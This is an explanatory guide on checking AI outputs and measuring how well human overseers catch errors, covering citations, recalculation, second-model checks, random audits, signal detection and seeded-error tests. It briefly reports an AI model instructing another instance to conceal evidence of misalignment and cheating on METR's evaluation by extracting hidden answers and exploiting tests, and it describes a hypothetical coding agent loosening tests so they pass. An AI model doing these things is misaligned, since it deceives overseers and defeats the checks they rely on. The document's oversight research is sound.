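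### Returning to sources, calculations and files

If an output cites a source, the overseer can find the document through a library or official database, read the cited passage in context, and compare it with the claim. This usually takes minutes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on how people handle false AI answers, reports that citations tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone can increase it. General warnings that the system may make mistakes had weak and mixed effects.

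Few of those experiments measured whether people opened the sources, and Blanchard and colleagues distinguish trying to verify from succeeding. A reader may open a real judgment, see the right names at the top and miss that it decides a different point. Some lawyers have not checked at all, and courts in several jurisdictions have punished them for filing documents with invented citations. The courts treated this as a failure of professional checking, not an excusable fault in the tool.

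Other outputs depend on a calculation or on how the system read a fact, and the overseer can redo that step alone. Suppose a system recommends refusing a loan because repayments of £780 a month would take 52% of the applicant's income, above the lender's limit of 40%. The overseer opens the payslip and sees that the applicant earns £1,500 every two weeks, or about £3,250 a month. The system has treated two weeks' pay as a month's, and the repayments would take only 24%.

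She would have missed it if she had divided £780 by the £1,500 in the system's summary. She has to take the figures from the original record and choose the step herself, by asking what would make the recommendation wrong.

Rechecking one claim can help even when the same model does it. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes this partly to the model being able to concentrate on one doubtful claim when it receives finished work. A targeted lookup or recalculation may then turn up evidence that earlier attempts left out. Those attempts had the same tools but did not use them on that claim.

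An overseer can check an AI agent's report of its work by looking at the result. If the agent reports that it has sent 40 invoices and archived the old records, she opens the outbox and the archive, counts the items and compares them with a copy from before the agent started. She also looks for changes the report omits. She needs access to the files and to logs that the agent cannot edit. Keeping the logs out of the agent's control is reasonable given METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed incidents to METR in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intended.

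A log can show that an action took place, but not whether it was right. For example, all 40 invoices in an outbox may have the wrong amounts.

### Changing the input

An overseer can also alter a case and run the system again. If the system scores job applications, for example, the score should fall when she removes a required licence and stay the same when she changes only the applicant's name. She needs permission to run test cases and must know which changes should matter. If the system's answers vary by chance, she should repeat each run. Each run usually takes few resources, and she does not need to know the correct score for any applicant.

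A version of this test already exists for software security. A collection called PrimeVul pairs functions (short pieces of a program) that contain a security flaw with repaired versions of the same functions. A good auditor should flag the flawed version and clear the repaired one. According to *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), language models rarely judge both versions correctly. In their own experiments, the model Kimi K2.6 flagged almost everything and was right about only 22% of the repaired functions. Testing it only on flawed code would have made it look much more accurate.

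A system can pass such tests and still be wrong. If a valuation tool prices every house 20% too low, its estimate will still rise when the overseer adds a bedroom and stay the same when she changes the owner's name.

### Asking a second model

An overseer can get a second opinion by giving another model the original material and question, without the first model's answer, and investigating where the two disagree. This takes little effort and needs no expertise until a disagreement appears, but it can miss a mistake that both models make.

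A model is a poor judge of its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had produced each one. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Checking by a model from another family improved results most, and self-checking improved them least.

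How much a second checker adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of wrong outputs. If their misses are independent, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. The general formula for two checkers with the same miss rate is:

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is each checker's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same errors. If m is 0.1 and r is 0.5, both checkers miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%, of the errors. Out of 1,000 wrong outputs, one checker would miss 100. A second would reduce that to 10 if the misses were independent, but only to 55 at this correlation.

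Correlations of about this size occur among leading models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A panel of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompt styles each, had an average correlation of 0.21, which made it statistically equivalent to roughly 3.5 independent judges.

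Using a different company's model did not help in this experiment. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' results, but they tested openly available models of up to 72 billion parameters, mostly on problems with a definite answer, whereas Hossain and colleagues tested newer and stronger models on judgments of quality. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Another developer's model is probably still a better choice for checking an output than the model that produced it, but an organisation should not assume that the two models' errors are independent.

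Hossain and colleagues found that leading models were much more independent of the small ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. But a useful second checker also has to be good at the task, and the small models were right only 66% of the time. Adding them to a panel of six leading models raised the accuracy of its majority vote slightly, from 90% to 91.5%, but the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok did better without them, at 93.3%.

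To learn how often two checkers miss the same errors, an organisation can collect real errors its system has made and record which ones each checker misses. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) warns against using artificial errors or another system's errors, since a checker may be excellent at catching those but miss the ones this system tends to make.

The same reasoning applies to people. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, notes that an extra reader who settles disagreements can correct the AI's errors only when the human readers do not share them. Disagreements also take time to settle. In a Swedish breast screening trial cited in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, replacing the second radiologist with AI halved the number of independent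 human readings, but 38% more cases went to arbitration.

### Checkers that trust reassurance

A second checker may also miss an error because it relies on the first one's report. Liu and Gao tested this with language models that audited code for security flaws after reading notes from an analysis tool. The researchers falsified some of the notes, either to report a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or to report an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

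Liu and Gao ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four vendors. False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually recognise a false assurance but often did not check for one during the audit. Liu and Gao suggest that the model stops searching after an assurance because, unlike an alarm, it doesn't point to a problem to look for.

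Instructions to be careful did not reliably solve the problem. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the functions the researchers had used to choose that wording, but by only 7 points on new functions, a gain that could have been due to chance. A separate step that compared each claim with the code and listed the claims the code contradicted worked better. On 300 new pairs, it raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

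These were models, not people, and the researchers wrote the false notes themselves. Still, the pattern resembles automation bias, and it gives overseers a reason to check a system's claims that everything is in order at least as much as its warnings.

### A coding agent reports that a bug is fixed

Suppose a company's billing program leaves out purchases made on the last day of the month. A coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software, reports that it has fixed the bug and that all 212 tests pass. Each test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. The overseer could check the fix as follows.

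| What she opens or runs | What she compares | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's complaint and the old version of the program | The wrong bill in the complaint with the bill she gets | She cannot reproduce the fault, so she has no way to tell whether the change cured it |
| The list of changed lines | The changes with what the repair should need | The agent deleted or loosened a test, or wrote code that corrects only this customer's bill |
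| All the tests, on a clean copy of the new version | The number run, skipped and passed with the number before the change | Only 205 of the 212 tests now run |
| The agent's new test, on the old version | Its result there with its result on the new version | It passes on both, so it does not detect the bug |
| The new version with other dates, such as 28 February or a minute before midnight on 30 April | Each total with one she adds up from the purchase records | The bill is right for the month in the complaint but wrong for another |
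| The computer's own log of commands | The time of the last test run with the time of the last edit | The agent changed the code after it ran the tests |

The agent reports that it fixed the bug and that all 212 tests pass. The tests could pass with the bug still present, either because none of them covers the last day of the month or because the agent changed the one that did. Running the new test on the old version is quick and especially informative, since a test that detects the bug must fail there.

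Someone who cannot program could still reproduce the complaint and try other dates, but would need help reading the changed lines. If she asks another model to review them, she should give it the complaint and the code but not the agent's report. After the release, she can compare the next month's bills with the purchase records to see whether the repair works for real customers.

### Testing a whole system before relying on it

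An organisation can measure how often its system is wrong by collecting its own test set and withholding it from the developer. Checks on single outputs do not provide this error rate. Staff draw several hundred past cases at random, establish the right answer for each from evidence independent of the system, and set the required score before they run the test. They should also report results separately for important groups of cases, since a good average can hide poor performance in one of them.

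Establishing the right answers is usually the most expensive part. The set of cases also becomes less useful over time, because patients, equipment and customers change, and because a developer who sees the cases or learns the results often enough can adjust the system to suit those cases. If the system runs on the developer's computers, the organisation needs an agreement that the developer will not keep the cases.

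A test set can also contain wrong answers. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing how managers at a large US hospital evaluated five AI tools for radiology. The tools estimated children's bone age, outlined brain tumours, sorted chest X-rays by urgency, and looked for breast cancer in mammograms and ultrasound images. All five had high reported accuracy but performed poorly when the hospital tried them on its own cases. One manager called the brain tumour tool's outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

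The developers had measured accuracy by how often a tool agreed with labels that experts had given the images. In its pilots, the hospital did much the same with its own experts. For bone age, it averaged the opinions of two senior radiologists, and for chest X-rays it used the consensus of two. It added pathology results or a three-month follow-up, where available, only for the two breast tools. Some of the poor results may therefore reflect disagreement between the hospital's experts and those who labelled the developers' images. The managers came to suspect this and began to ask how certain the experts' labels were. Radiologists at work also draw on other tests and the patient's history, which the labels did not capture.

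A pilot is more informative when it compares outputs with what later happened. The hospital can run a tool without showing its output to the radiologists, then compare that output with biopsies and later diagnoses. This can take months or years, and it leaves gaps. Doctors seldom biopsy patients who appear healthy, so a cancer that both the tool and the radiologist missed may take a long time to surface.

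Pilots also give misleading results when the cases handled with AI differ from those handled without it. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, some radiologists used the AI software for examinations it had already tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest. A simple comparison of the two groups would have partly compared easy cases with hard ones, so the researchers had to change their analysis plan. An organisation can avoid this by assigning cases to each group at random and making sure staff keep to the assignment.

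### Random audits and the rule of three

Once a system is in use, an organisation can audit it by drawing a random sample from all its outputs, including those nobody complained about, and checking each sampled output against independent evidence. Auditing only suspicious cases would uncover more errors per hour but would not give the overall error rate.

A sample often contains no errors, but the organisation can still estimate an upper limit for the error rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If there are no events in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event rate is about 3/n, provided that n is greater than 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An audit of 300 cases that finds no errors therefore supports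 the statement, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is under about 1%.

The rule follows from the chance of finding no errors in n random cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true error rate is p. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. For instance, if the error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 cases would contain no errors only about 4.9% of the time, so finding none is good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

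To support a claim that the error rate is under 0.1%, the organisation would need 3,000 cases with no errors. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours, compared with 50 hours for 300 cases. If the auditor finds one error among 300 cases, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If she catches only half of them, finding no errors in 300 cases supports only the claim that the error rate is under 2%. The result also applies only to the mix of cases in the sample. If 30 of the 300 patients were children, the audit shows only that the error rate for children is probably below about 10%. If the developer replaces the model, the old sample no longer describes the system in use.

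### Tasks without a known right answer

All of these methods become harder when nobody has a correct answer to compare with the output. Lebovitz and colleagues describe outlining brain tumours as a task with no absolute measure of performance, in which radiologists' own outlines vary widely. A hospital can still find inconsistencies by changing the input, but it cannot learn which outline is right that way.

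Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried expert judgment instead. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not find the answers online. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. These reviewers had already spent months on the same questions, so they had formed an unusually thorough judgment of their own before reading the agents' work.

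They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had drawn broad conclusions from small or hand-picked data. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same failures appeared.

The researchers also read the agents' logs and code, and found nothing seriously wrong with the reporting and no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had written code to reproduce every result. An overseer who checked only whether the agents had done what they reported would therefore have passed both papers, even though the experts found the research itself unacceptable.

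The AI reviewers were only partly helpful. Across about 15 rounds, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the experts later identified, but listed them beside minor complaints. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Because both papers were bad, the experiment cannot show whether the stricter tool could have recognised a good one.

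Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Each review also took an expert days of work, so few organisations could use this method routinely.

### Outputs beyond the overseer's expertise

An overseer who cannot judge a whole answer may be able to judge parts of it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult questions, 76 of which an AI model had answered wrongly. Seeing the model's answers helped people on the questions it had got right but did not meaningfully help them on the others. The study found no such imbalance when people instead answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. Someone still has to divide the question sensibly, and people who each check only one part can miss an error in how the parts fit together.

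A stronger check is possible for mathematics and some software. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that tests whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the stated assumptions and earlier steps. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from those assumptions unless the proof assistant has a fault, which is a small risk. The overseer does not need to understand the proof or trust the system that wrote it.

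An overseer who relies on a machine-checked proof still needs to understand the theorem. Suppose an AI system writes a program to sort lists and proves that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy that theorem too. The theorem also has to state that the output contains exactly the items that went in. An overseer should therefore read the formal statement and its definitions, and use the proof assistant to list any assumptions or unproved steps the proof relies on.

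A proof also does not show that its assumptions hold outside the computer. For example, a proof that an insulin pump's software never exceeds a safe dose if the glucose sensor is accurate would not protect against a faulty sensor. Many outputs can't be proved correct because nobody can formally define what they are meant to identify, such as a bleed on a scan.

### Test scores that a system can game

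A test with definite answers can still mislead if the system finds a way to score well without doing the task. METR had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had evaluated using the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

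| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The estimate changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating, and METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Instead, it relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. An organisation that tests a system with hidden answers should therefore keep those answers where the system cannot reach them and read a sample of the system's attempts, especially the successful ones.

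METR's report also shows why it helps to ask who controls an outside evaluation. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. It also says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

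## Measuring whether an overseer catches errors

An organisation that knows which checks its overseers should make still has to find out whether the overseers catch errors. It can easily count how often an overseer overrides the system or makes the right final decision, but both figures can make a careless overseer look good.

### Why override rates and accuracy mislead

If 1% of a system's outputs are wrong, an overseer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. One who catches 80% of the errors but wrongly rejects 10% of the correct outputs is right only 89.9% of the time, so ranking the two by accuracy would put the overseer who approves everything first.

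*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026), a review of AI in clinical chemistry, describes the same problem with rare events such as contaminated specimens. Missing them may harm patients but has little effect on overall accuracy. The review recommends reporting missed events and false alerts separately, along with how much manual checking the alerts cause.

An override rate doesn't measure whether an overseer catches errors either. A rate of 5% could come from someone who rejects all the incorrect outputs, and only those, of a system that errs 5% of the time, or from someone who rejects one output in 20 at random. If a new version of the system errs half as often, a good overseer's override rate should fall even though her ability has not changed.

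### Sensitivity and response bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying signal detection theory to AI oversight. The theory separates an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well she distinguishes errors from correct output, from her response bias, which is how readily she reports an error given the evidence she perceives. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either.

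The theory assumes that each output seems more or less suspicious to the overseer. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but impressions of right and wrong outputs each vary around their own average in a bell-shaped curve, so some right outputs look worse than some wrong ones. The overseer sets a threshold and rejects any output that seems more suspicious than that. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, and response bias is where she sets the threshold.

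To measure both, an organisation gives her outputs that it already knows to be right or wrong, and calculates two rates:

hit rate H = wrong outputs she rejects ÷ all wrong outputs

false-alarm rate F = right outputs she rejects ÷ all right outputs

Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) follow from these:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the overseer rejects right and wrong outputs equally often. A positive c means she is reluctant to reject outputs, and a negative c means she rejects them readily.

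Suppose two overseers each judge the same 200 outputs, of which 50 are wrong and 150 are right.

| | First overseer | Second overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 40 of 50 (H = 0.80) | 48 of 50 (H = 0.96) |
| Right outputs rejected | 15 of 150 (F = 0.10) | 90 of 150 (F = 0.60) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 1.50 |
| Response bias, c | 0.22 | −1.00 |
| Share of her rejections that are justified | 73% | 35% |

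The second overseer catches more errors because she rejects most of what she sees, but she is worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If the first overseer lowered her threshold for rejecting outputs until she also caught 96% of the errors, the theory predicts that she would reject about 53 of the right outputs, compared with the second overseer's 90.

The second overseer misses 8 fewer errors but raises 75 more false alarms, so she does less harm overall only if a missed error is more than about nine times as harmful as a false alarm. If both overseers kept the same rates of misses and false alarms at work, where only 1% of outputs might be wrong, a missed error would have to be about 310 times as harmful. The d′ and c scores can also help in choosing a remedy. The second overseer needs to learn to recognise errors better, whereas someone with a high d′ and the wrong threshold may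 only need clearer instructions about when to reject an output.

The 200 cases are too few to show which of them discriminates better, though. The difference of 0.63 in d′ could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.4. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference in c.

Research on oversight has already used signal detection measures. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people validated information that an AI had extracted. The information they received beforehand and the layout of the material on screen both affected how well they detected errors.

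Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the measures to five language models acting as overseers. Each model judged restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's criteria. A customer review that revealed the problem was always visible. The researchers varied only how the reviews were labelled and how much detail the recommending assistant gave about the checks it claimed to have made. The overseers caught over 99% of the errors whatever the level of detail, but more detailed accounts led some to reject more correct recommendations. In the most susceptible model, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. Two models, both from Anthropic, barely changed.

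Chen and colleagues plausibly interpret this as a shift in response bias, but a test with hardly any misses measures sensitivity badly. A hit rate of 100% makes z(H) infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to the number of rejections and one case to the total, which turns 50 hits out of 50 into 50.5 out of 51. d′ then depends partly on this correction. A useful test therefore needs some errors that even good candidates miss.

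### Measures of appropriate reliance

Studies of AI advice mostly measure something other than whether people catch errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement about how to measure appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions. Some also counted how often people agreed with the AI or changed their answer after seeing its advice, but neither count shows whether the advice was right. Trust ratings do not measure error detection either, since people can highly trust a system that agrees with them without being able to spot its errors.

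The traditional approach measures how often an overseer relies too much on wrong advice (over-reliance) or too little on right advice (under-reliance). For an overseer who can only accept or reject outputs, these rates are 1 − H and F. The first overseer in the example accepts 20% of the system's wrong outputs and rejects 10% of its right ones. The second accepts 4% of the wrong outputs and rejects 60% of the right ones.

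Schemmer and colleagues objected in 2023 that a right decision may come from judging the advice well or just from happening to hold the same opinion. Their measures therefore require the person to answer before seeing the advice, and count only cases where either the person or the AI is right, but not both:

relative AI reliance = switches to the right answer ÷ cases where she starts wrong and the AI is right

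relative self-reliance = right answers she keeps ÷ cases where she starts right and the AI is wrong

Suppose the AI is right in 150 of 200 cases. The overseer starts out wrong in 30 of these and switches to the right answer in 24, so her relative AI reliance is 80%. In the 50 cases where the AI is wrong, she starts out right in 40 and keeps her answer in 32, so her relative self-reliance is also 80%.

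The second measure leaves out mistakes that the overseer shares with the system, which is a serious gap for oversight. If she started out right in only 5 of the 50 cases and kept all 5 answers, her relative self-reliance would be 100%, even if she approved the other 45 wrong outputs. A third approach in the review, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed, counts shared mistakes, but only two of the 22 experiments used it.

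In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI's advice generally improved the experts' performance, but they abandoned a correct first judgment after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Recording the first estimates made it possible to distinguish errors the AI caused from errors the experts would have made anyway.

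Numerical estimates also allow a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. This measures how far she moved towards the AI's estimate, but not whether she should have.

| Measure | What the organisation must record | What it can miss |
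|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Whether she accepted each output | Whether she was right to |
| Overall accuracy | Her decision and the right answer | Missed errors, when errors are rare |
| d′ and c | Her decision and whether each output was right | Whether the system changed her mind |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance | Her final decision, the advice and the right answer | Whether she judged the advice or happened to agree |
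| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | All of these, plus her answer before the advice | Mistakes she shares with the system |
| Weight of advice | Her first and final estimates, and the AI's | Whether the advice was right |

H and F, with d′ and c calculated from them, are the best measures for someone whose job is to accept or reject outputs. Measures that need a first answer are useful for overseers who decide before seeing the system's verdict. For other overseers, they change the job during the test, because deciding first is itself a form of cognitive forcing. An overseer who normally works with the system's verdict already on her screen might therefore do better in the test than at work.

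### How many seeded errors a test needs

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation places among real or realistic cases to test whether the overseer catches it. Airport security and breast screening already use related methods. For AI oversight, staff could take past cases with settled answers, attach wrong outputs to some, and mix the cases into an examination or the overseer's normal queue. If they use the normal queue, they must make sure nobody acts on a seeded output.

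An overseer who catches 14 of 14 seeded errors has shown, with 95% confidence, that her detection rate is above 80%. Someone whose true rate was 80% would catch all 14 only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). Showing a rate above 90% with the same confidence would require catching 29 of 29, and showing a rate above 95% would require 59 of 59.

Without seeded errors, an overseer would have to review about 1,400 outputs to encounter 14 errors if the system errs 1% of the time. Someone would also have to establish the right answer for all 1,400 to know which were wrong, which would take over 230 hours at ten minutes each.

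A test with 14 errors and no allowed misses is short, but it fails many good candidates. Someone who catches 95% of errors would pass it only about half the time. A longer test can allow some misses and still exclude most people who catch 80% of errors or fewer.

| Pass mark | Passes if her true rate is 80% | Passes if it is 90% | Passes if it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 14 | 4% | 23% | 49% |
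| 21 of 22 | 5% | 34% | 70% |
| 45 of 50 | 5% | 62% | 96% |

Retakes weaken the guarantee, because a candidate with a true detection rate of 80% has about a 20% chance of passing at least one of five different versions of the 14-error test. The calculation also assumes that each error is a separate test of skill, whereas fourteen copies of the same mistake would show only that the candidate can recognize that mistake.

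The test needs correct outputs too, since someone who rejects everything will catch every seeded error. By the same arithmetic, a candidate who approves all 29 correct outputs in a test has shown, with 95% confidence, that her false-alarm rate is below 10%.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Examiners have a practical reason to make errors common in a test, but people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) connected this "prevalence effect" with searches for knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms. When the researchers cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Later experiments found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, dangerous items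 in baggage and signs of disease in medical images.

Experts at work are susceptible too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session.

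The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15 cancers that their group had missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The settings differed in more than prevalence, and the laboratory readers knew that they were in a study. But Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because people would presumably try harder when the patients seemed real.

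The paper does not report signal detection measures, but they can be calculated from these rates. Sensitivity (d′) is about 1.79 in the laboratory and about 1.37 in the clinic. The criterion (c) is about −0.28 in the laboratory and about 0.16 in the clinic. The radiologists therefore seem to have become more reluctant to report a cancer when cancers were rare. The sample is too small to show whether d′ also fell.

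Rare types of target can be hard to find even when they are mixed with more common ones. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, examined millions of searches for illegal items in a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer could similarly catch a system's usual mistakes and miss an unusual one, so a test should report results separately for each kind of error.

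Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets more often. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually lowers both hits and false alarms, which suggests that people demand stronger evidence and stop searching sooner. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) adds that some people develop a habit of answering "absent" too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention. A short examination is unlikely to reproduce either the habit or the lapses of attention.

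Adding reviewers may not help if they all tend to miss rare errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individual students missed 51% of these cells on average. Taking a majority vote made this worse, because most voters were more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell.

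Some experiments tested computer advice in searches for rare targets. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared software that marked suspicious areas of a mammogram immediately with software that marked them only after people had searched it themselves. Delaying the marks reduced misses without increasing false alarms. Earlier work had found that correct marks helped the search and incorrect ones harmed it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) also describes correct marks as a way to reduce the prevalence effect, with over-reliance as the drawback.

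Those experiments concern rare cancers, but an overseer also has to find the software's rare mistakes. If 0.5% of mammograms show a cancer and the software misses a tenth of those cancers, only one mammogram in 2,000 contains a cancer the software missed. People will probably miss many of these too, but the experiments do not show how detection changes as a system's errors become rarer.

### What happens when a test contains many errors

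A candidate's hit rate on an exam with many errors probably overstates the share of errors she will catch at work. Suppose the first overseer keeps her d′ of 2.12 at work, but her reluctance to reject grows as much as the radiologists' did in the clinic, raising her c by 0.44. Her hit rate would fall from 80% to about 66%, and her false-alarm rate from 10% to about 4%.

Her d′ may carry over from an examination to ordinary work better than her hit rate does. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory research in which prevalence did not affect a related measure of how well radiologists told diseased cases from healthy ones. An examination with many errors is therefore a sensible way to measure discrimination, while seeding a few errors in ordinary work better estimates her hit rate.

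Errors in a test can also change what people do afterwards. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool to earn 50 cents. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not error detection, but it suggests that a candidate who sees many errors during a test may learn to distrust the system.

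Epping and colleagues found a more direct effect in a field experiment with 290 people on a medical image platform. Two-thirds of the images were ordinary work, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. The other third had known answers, and participants received feedback and competed for prizes on them. When 20% of the known images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in their ordinary work. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, individuals missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

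Seeding with feedback can thus reduce misses as well as measure them, but an organisation that seeds heavily may be measuring people whose behaviour the seeding has changed. If it stops seeding after the audit, the improvement may not last. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that known targets with feedback reduced misses in visual search, but the benefit depended on how often the probes contained the same kind of target. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

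### Other reasons a good score may not carry over to the job

Candidates in an announced examination know that some outputs are wrong, so they may search harder than usual. Adding test cases to normal work avoids this if they look like real cases. Evans and colleagues gave their test cases fictitious names and histories, and revealed that a case was a test only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. All the radiologists had agreed to take part, which shows that overseers can know that tests will occur without knowing which cases are tests.

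Seeded errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, every error broke a single criterion and the evidence was on screen, so near-perfect detection there is weak evidence of how well people catch concealed errors. Mistakes the system has made are better test material. Evans and colleagues took some of their inserted cancers from mammograms that radiologists had read as normal a year or two before screening found the disease. Even a collection of real errors is biased, because it contains only those that someone eventually discovered.

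Disputed answers can make a good overseer look worse than she is. Suppose 5 of the 150 "right" outputs in the example were actually wrong, and the first overseer rejected all 5. The examiner would have counted those rejections as false alarms. Counting them as hits would make her hit rate 45 of 55 and her false-alarm rate 10 of 145, and would raise her d′ from 2.12 to about 2.39.

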